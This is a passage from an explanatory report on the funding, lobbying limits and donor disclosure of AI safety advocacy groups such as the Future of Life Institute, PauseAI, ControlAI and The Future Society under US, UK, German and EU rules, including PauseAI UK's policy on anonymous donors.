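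Individuals, ordinary companies and 501(c)(4)s do not have to follow the private foundation rules. If the £600,000 came from an American 501(c)(4), the London group could spend all of it on lobbying for the ban.

### The Future of Life Institute: one American charity

The Future of Life Institute, a 501(c)(3), lobbies in Europe under its own name and registers where required. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to charitable organisations and $5.0 million on staff, according to its *Finances*. If the institute uses the American spending test, it can spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying worldwide, about 2% of its 2025 spending.

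The institute's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Future of Life Institute* (2026), names three people who lobby for it, including its president, Max Tegmark. But it lists the institute's 2025 spending on German lobbying as €0 and its lobbying staff as 0.00 full-time equivalents. These figures may be fair, since the entry describes only occasional events and meetings, but they make the register much more informative about the institute's donors than about its lobbying.

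Even the donor information in the German register is incomplete, because it shows which foundation gave the money but not where the foundation got it. The entry lists the Lightcone Foundation as the source of almost all the gifts the institute received in 2025. On its own website, the institute calls the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin its largest donor "by far", and says that it did little fundraising in 2025 and covered the shortfall from funds that work as an endowment. The two accounts would be consistent if Lightcone holds that endowment, but the institute does not mention Lightcone there.

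Disclosure has still improved. The 2023 entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Future of Life Institute*, carried a note that the institute had refused to give some of the information. The current version has no such note and includes audited accounts.

### PauseAI: separate national bodies

PauseAI's founders set up PauseAI UK Ltd on 28 December 2023, PauseAI US on 24 January 2024 and the Dutch foundation on 13 February 2024, according to an earlier version of PauseAI's legal page. PauseAI US is a Californian non-profit corporation with 501(c)(3) status.

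Each body can offer donors the tax relief its own country allows. Americans get no deduction for giving directly to the Dutch foundation, so PauseAI points them to PauseAI US. They can tell PauseAI US that they would like their money to support PauseAI Global, but only as a "non-binding preference". PauseAI US must be free to keep the money, because US law treats a gift that an American charity has to pass on to a foreign body as a gift to that body, which would not be deductible.

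Separate bodies also have separate legal limits. The American lobbying limit applies to what PauseAI US spends, not to a march that the British group pays for in London. The drawback is more paperwork. For example, the German group has had its own entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *PauseAI Germany* (2026), as a citizens' movement since 28 January 2026.

The federation would probably need only one entry in the EU Transparency Register, which under the register's guidelines would include the national chapters' activities and resources where relevant. This could affect which donors are named publicly. Suppose one supporter gave €17,000 to a national chapter with a budget of €120,000. If the chapter registered alone, it would have to name the supporter, because the gift is 14% of its budget. In a single entry for a federation with a budget of €500,000, the gift would be 3.4%, and the supporter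 could stay anonymous.

### ControlAI: a British company and a 501(c)(4)

Neither of ControlAI's two organisations faces a US limit on lobbying spending, because one is a British company and the other is a 501(c)(4). This suits ControlAI's work, which includes writing draft bills for both the UK and the US. A 501(c)(3) could do that only within its lobbying limit.

The drawback is that neither organisation can easily take money from private foundations. A foundation would have to use expenditure responsibility and exclude lobbying from the grant, and lobbying is most of what ControlAI does. ControlAI's unrestricted money therefore has to come mainly from individuals, companies and other bodies that can fund lobbying.

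The Bundestag's lobby register (2026) has an entry for ControlAI's Washington office, last updated on 11 November 2026. It lists one donor, Secure Future Research, and no spending or staff time on German lobbying from February to December 2025. ControlAI first registered on 19 January 2026. By March it had one employee in Germany, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), so the entry for 2026 should show more spending and staff time. A separate lobbyist's entry lists Control AI US Inc as a client, also with no payment in 2025.

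### What AI policy groups declare

The Future Society, an American 501(c)(3) that works on AI governance, has an unusually detailed entry in the EU Transparency Register. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the entry as of 23 September 2024, lists five funders and a 2023 budget of €1,990,992. A group with that budget had to name only funders who gave more than €199,099, but The Future Society also named the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which gave €155,000. The five gifts total €1,921,000, or 96% of the budget.

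The table sets this entry beside the German ones, which have more recent figures for the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI.

| Group and record | Money declared | Named funders | Lobbying staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, EU register, 2023 | Budget of €1,990,992 | DALHAP Investments €750,000; Silicon Valley Community Foundation €377,000; Future of Life Institute €365,000; Laidir Foundation €274,000; Patrick J. McGovern Foundation €155,000 | Four people, equal to two full-time |
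| Future of Life Institute, German register, 2025 | Gifts of about €38.5 million | Lightcone Foundation, about €38.46 million | Three people named, 0.00 full-time equivalents |
| ControlAI's US arm, German register, February to December 2025 | Gifts of €110,001 to €120,000 | Secure Future Research, the whole amount | One person named, 0.00 full-time equivalents |

Some of these names do not show who originally provided the money. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages donor-advised funds for many people, so its name does not identify whose money The Future Society received. The entry also does not name the owners of DALHAP Investments, which is a company. The Future Society gets 10% to 12.5% of its revenue from sponsors of its yearly conference, but the rule does not require it to name them because each provides only about 1% of its budget.

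The Future Society's entry in the EU Transparency Register lists seven meetings at the top level of the European Commission between August 2022 and June 2024. Two may be the same meeting, since both are listed for the same day with the same official. The other five were about the AI Act. The organisation gave its Boston address for both its head office and its EU office. It held at least four of the five AI Act meetings online or in Brussels, using a team equivalent to two full-time staff.

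The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, another AI policy group, are also in the EU register, as Benifei's meeting records show. ControlAI and the PauseAI groups appear to have no entries. That would fit ControlAI's work so far, which has been in national parliaments. PauseAI UK's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026 is harder to explain, because only registered groups may speak at or co-organise events there. A registered partner may have taken the formal role, or a PauseAI body may have registered under a hard-to-find name. ControlAI and the PauseAI groups can lawfully meet MEPs without registering.

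### The £600,000 grant under each set of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to the London group's grant, assuming the grant comes from a private American foundation that does not act for a government. The answers about particular uses are an interpretation of the rules.

| Rules | May the group accept it? | Must someone publish the foundation's name? | What may it not pay for? |
|---|---|---|---|
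| US tax law | Yes, with expenditure responsibility | Yes, the foundation lists its grants in its own public tax return | Lobbying, elections and anything that is not charitable |
| English company law | Yes | No | Nothing beyond the terms of the grant |
| English charity law, if the founders set up a research charity | Yes | Not normally | Work outside the charity's purposes |
| UK electoral law | Yes, unless the foundation gives it for regulated spending | No | Election campaigning, if the foundation gave it for that |
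| UK consultant lobbying register | Yes | No | Nothing |
| UK foreign influence scheme | Yes | No | Nothing |
| UK broadcasting law | Yes | No | Television or radio adverts, which the group cannot buy with any money |
| EU Transparency Register | Yes | Yes, with the amount | Nothing |
| German lobbying register | Yes | Yes, with the amount as a range | Nothing |
| French general and Irish registers | Yes | No | Nothing |
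| EU political advertising rules | Yes | Only if the foundation pays for an advert directly | Adverts about a vote in the last three months, which a British-controlled group cannot buy with any money |
| Planned EU directive on foreign lobbying | Yes | No | Nothing |

The European rules let the group take the grant and mostly govern disclosure, while the American rules govern how the money can be spent. The terms that most affect the group's daily work are therefore in a private agreement with the foundation, which no European regulator enforces. If the group broke that agreement by spending grant money on lobbying, the foundation could demand the money back and would itself have a problem with the IRS, but the group would not have broken British law.

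### Private in London, public in Brussels

As long as the London group works only in Britain, it does not have to tell the public who provides 60% of its budget. An MP who wanted to know would have to ask the group or search American foundations' tax returns for a mention of it.

That changes once the group opens its Brussels office and joins the EU register. Its entry will name both the foundation and the individual who gave £150,000, so an MP could use the EU register to look up who funds a British campaign.

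The information would be out of date, because registrants report on their last closed financial year. The Future Society's entry in September 2024, for example, showed figures from 2023. A foundation that made its first grant to the London group in January 2027 might not appear in the group's entry until 2028.

A group that withholds its donors' names can lose its access to EU institutions. The Secretariat suspended MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán, in response to a 2025 complaint that it had failed to disclose its budget and funding sources. The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions* reports that the think tank disputed the matter.

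### PauseAI UK's policy on anonymous donors

British law lets PauseAI UK accept most gifts with few checks on the donor. The group set its own rules for accepting gifts in 2026 because much of the funding available to it came on condition that the donor not be named publicly.

PauseAI UK's policy distinguishes donors who are anonymous to the public from those who are anonymous even to the group. It rejects large gifts from donors it cannot identify. An outsider could never confirm that the group did not know who a donor was, and the board could not confirm that the director did not know, so the group could not prove that an anonymous donor had no influence. The group also has to avoid taking money from people under sanctions.

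PauseAI UK requires anyone who gives it more than £1,000 to provide a name, email address and country of residence. It then runs a quick check for sanctions, political office and public notoriety. It collects these details for gifts below its main threshold so that it can notice someone splitting a large gift into several small ones.

Above £10,000, the group also asks for:

- the donor's nationality and the name on the account that will make the payment;
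- where the money comes from;
- whether the donor is acting for, or receiving funds from, a third party or foreign power;
- whether the donor will remain solvent after making the gift;
- any major financial interests related to AI, apart from broad holdings such as index funds.

The board then decides whether to accept the gift. An investment in AI does not usually disqualify a donor, but the group worries about holdings that might give the donor a reason to steer the campaign, for example towards Anthropic and away from OpenAI. Gifts from donors with such holdings must be unrestricted, and the group promises to return the money if they try to influence its strategy. It applies similar checks to advisers who recommend grants, since some can direct as much money as a major donor.

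The group gives several reasons for letting donors stay anonymous. An employee of an AI company might fear retaliation at work. A donor who also supports American candidates might fear that industry-funded political groups would attack those candidates. Others fund think tanks that do not want to be associated with street protest. Some donors want to avoid appeals from other charities or value their privacy.

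It also acknowledges the disadvantages of anonymity. A secret donor could be an investor betting on a fall in AI companies' shares, a company seeking rules that hurt its rivals, or a foreign interest that wants tighter regulation in Britain than at home. The group's message that wanting a pause is an ordinary opinion is also weaker if its own supporters will not say publicly that they want one. Joseph Miller, the director, would prefer to publish every donation.

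The checks go well beyond what the law requires. They resemble the "Know Your Donor" duty in the Representation of the People Bill, which would cover only regulated donations above £11,180. Their weakness is that everyone who applies them belongs to the campaign. All four board members are long-standing PauseAI members, and donations pay Miller's salary. The public has to trust their judgment without seeing the answers. PauseAI UK could make their judgment easier to trust by publishing the share of its income that comes from anonymous donors and how many of those donors work for AI companies.

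Joining the EU Transparency Register might make it impossible to keep the promise of anonymity. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, so if it registered alone, any donor who gave much more than £10,000 would exceed both of the register's disclosure thresholds. Under its policy, the group asks roughly the same donors the fuller questions.

### The dispute over American philanthropy

Critics argue that a few wealthy Americans shape Europe's AI laws by funding the organisations that advise its lawmakers. *What if US interest drives Brussels' most influential think tanks* (2025), published by The Good Lobby, gives the broadest figures, which come from the investigative outlet Follow the Money. Of about €350 million in funding for Brussels think tanks, at least €115 million came from American sources, more than from any other country. But the American total covers all policy subjects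 and includes money from both philanthropies and multinationals, mainly large technology companies, so it does not show how much AI safety donors contribute.

Officials have reason to take the issue seriously. HCSP (2026), a study by the French government's strategy and planning commission, finds that the EU has partly delegated producing ideas and studies to outside bodies. It describes think tanks as valuable to decision-makers but also as a means of influence, sometimes promoting a specific agenda.

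The Future Society's entry is better evidence about AI in particular. The Future Society, an American organisation with five main funders, met senior Commission officials about the AI Act at least five times in nine months. One of those funders was the Future of Life Institute, which was lobbying on the same law. An official who heard similar views from both and did not check the register might have taken them for independent opinions. The funding does not show that the institute told The Future Society what to say, since donors tend to fund groups that already agree with them.

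Funding is also concentrated among research bodies. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, says in an undated statement that most of its funding up to then had come from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2022, Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in the Horizon programme, which places AI specialists in government and Congress in Washington.

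NEWS.am, summarising a Politico article, reports that the Future of Life Institute influenced some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act, and that most people regarded its work in Brussels as effective. Some worried that it drew attention from more pressing problems to unlikely threats. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* relays the criticism that the institute's proposed limits on open-source AI would protect the technology giants by making it harder for start-ups to compete.

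That last charge fits poorly with the Politico account, in which Google and Microsoft lost out to the institute's arguments. Both could still be partly true, since a rule can burden a large company but burden its smaller rivals more.

The Future of Life Institute replies that its donors do not set its policies. It takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies building artificial general intelligence. Elon Musk funded its first research grants, but it now refuses donations from his AI company. It says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and Buterin has said the same, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, sits on its five-member board and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. GovAI accepts nothing from for-profit organisations.

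These commitments address the accusation that donors control the groups they fund, but do less to address the concern that donors influence which groups exist. If American foundations fund organisations focused on human extinction and nobody funds those focused on issues such as AI in welfare offices, lawmakers will hear more about extinction even if no donor interferes. Public disclosure helps people notice this imbalance but cannot correct it.

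The groups' other reply is that companies spend far more. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high* (2025) reports that the digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The 2023 figure was 57 times The Future Society's entire budget for that year. Across all sectors, LobbyControl (2026) counts 173 companies and trade associations that each declare at least €1 million a year in EU lobbying spending. Together they declare €381.75 million, an average of about €2.2 million each, which is more than The Future Society's entire 2023 budget.

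The Future of Life Institute is much larger, but it still spends far less than the industry. Apart from grants, it spent about $19.5 million worldwide in 2025. At the exchange rate that Energy Daily uses for the industry's figure, that is roughly €16.6 million, or 11% of what digital companies spent on lobbying the EU. The institute's spending on EU lobbying must have been far lower, given the American limit on lobbying. Amazon, Apple and Meta are among the industry's biggest spenders, so much of its money is also American, and an objection to American influence applies to them at least as strongly.

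A small group with good legal drafting can have more influence than its budget suggests, so records of meetings are a useful addition to spending figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, was a rapporteur for the "AI omnibus", a set of changes to simplify the AI Act. MP of the Week's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026) lists 19 meetings that he held in that role between February and April 2026. He met OpenAI, IBM, Adobe and Mastercard, as well as a civil liberties group and a doctors' organisation. The list includes no identifiable AI safety group, although one row lacks a name. He had met the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI in 2025, before this work began. The list leaves out emails and conversations with his staff, and the groups may have concentrated on other MEPs, such as Benifei, who met The Future Society about the same changes in January 2026.
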